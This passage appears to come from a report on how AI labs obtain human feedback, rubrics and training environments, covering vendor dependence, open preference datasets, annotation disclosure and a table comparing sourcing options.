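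A program can check that the dates in a plan match, but it can't easily tell whether a boss would like the plan. Vendors therefore hire experts to write rubrics, some with more than a hundred criteria, and the experts' opinions enter training again. Even simple checks can be wrong. When OpenAI examined 138 problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them.

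Environments protect a lab better than comparisons do if a vendor later refuses to supply the lab. A lab with its own copy of an environment can run the same task thousands of times, and the vendor can't take the copy back. But tasks lose their value once models solve them reliably, so the lab still needs a steady supply of new ones.

The companies that sell human judgments increasingly sell these tasks too. Mercor, for example, bought the environment builder Deeptune in 2026. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune about three months earlier, and said a possible purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. According to The Next Web, Mercor wants to own the environments, the experts who grade the agents and the benchmarks that define success.

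A lab that replaces comparisons with environments may end up depending on the same supplier for more. It can limit this dependence by building some environments itself or by insisting on receiving the source code, so that another company could repair and extend them.

### Open datasets and disclosure

Open datasets give a developer something to train on if it can't afford a vendor or has lost one. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons, which companies may use commercially. However, the answers it compares come from models that were popular in August 2024, so the judgments are of limited use for training a current model. If many developers train on the same free data, their models may also learn the same errors.

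Nvidia disclosed more than most companies do. It published its guidelines, named the vendor for each part of the dataset and reported that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five people judged each pair, but Nvidia kept only the three judgments that agreed most, then removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. The reported agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, is partly a result of this filtering and does not measure how much the annotators disagreed at first.

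Outsiders could test much more if each judgment came with a code for the annotator, the name of the vendor, the date and the version of the instructions. They could train a reward model on each vendor's judgments and compare the models' errors. They could also check whether annotators contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with PRISM. Both PRISM and Community Alignment identify annotators by code.

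Other tests need records that vendors rarely share. To find out whether distressing work changes later judgments, researchers would need to know what each annotator had seen before, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that public datasets often include timestamps but do not always identify annotators by code and often lack detailed records of who received which task.

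Records of the process would also help a lab choose the right remedy. Harvey and colleagues draw on 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five can look like disagreement in the finished data. If the instructions are ambiguous, the lab should rewrite them, because changing vendors would waste money without fixing the problem.

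Disclosure also has drawbacks. A record that lists a profession, a country and a date could identify a specialist in a small field. Labs would reveal something about their methods, and vendors may object to being named. The companies that Rädsch and colleagues tested did not allow their identities or exact prices to be published. A lab could instead give full records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only each vendor's share of its feedback. Outsiders could then measure how much the lab depends on each vendor, but they could not check whether the judgments are biased.

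The table compares each option with buying all feedback from one outside vendor.

| Option | Poor work | Narrow annotator pool | Errors shared with other labs | Leaks | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors with common items | Easier to detect | Better if pools differ | Little change if rivals use the same vendors | Worse | Better |
| In-house annotators | Easier to supervise | Often worse | Better | Better | Better, except for rare specialists |
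| AI feedback | Depends on the judge | Not corrected | Worse if labs share a judge | Better if the lab runs the judge | Moves to the judge's developer |
| People for hard cases only | Each mistake counts more | Not corrected | Unknown | Better, since fewer items leave the lab | Smaller orders, but scarcer experts |
| Checkable tasks and environments | Faulty checks remain | Matters less if a program can check the result | Worse if vendors resell tasks | Tasks still reveal plans | Better for copies the lab holds |
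| Open data and disclosure | Outsiders can test for it | Easier to see | Easier to see, but worse if many labs use the same data | Reveals some methods | Partial substitute |
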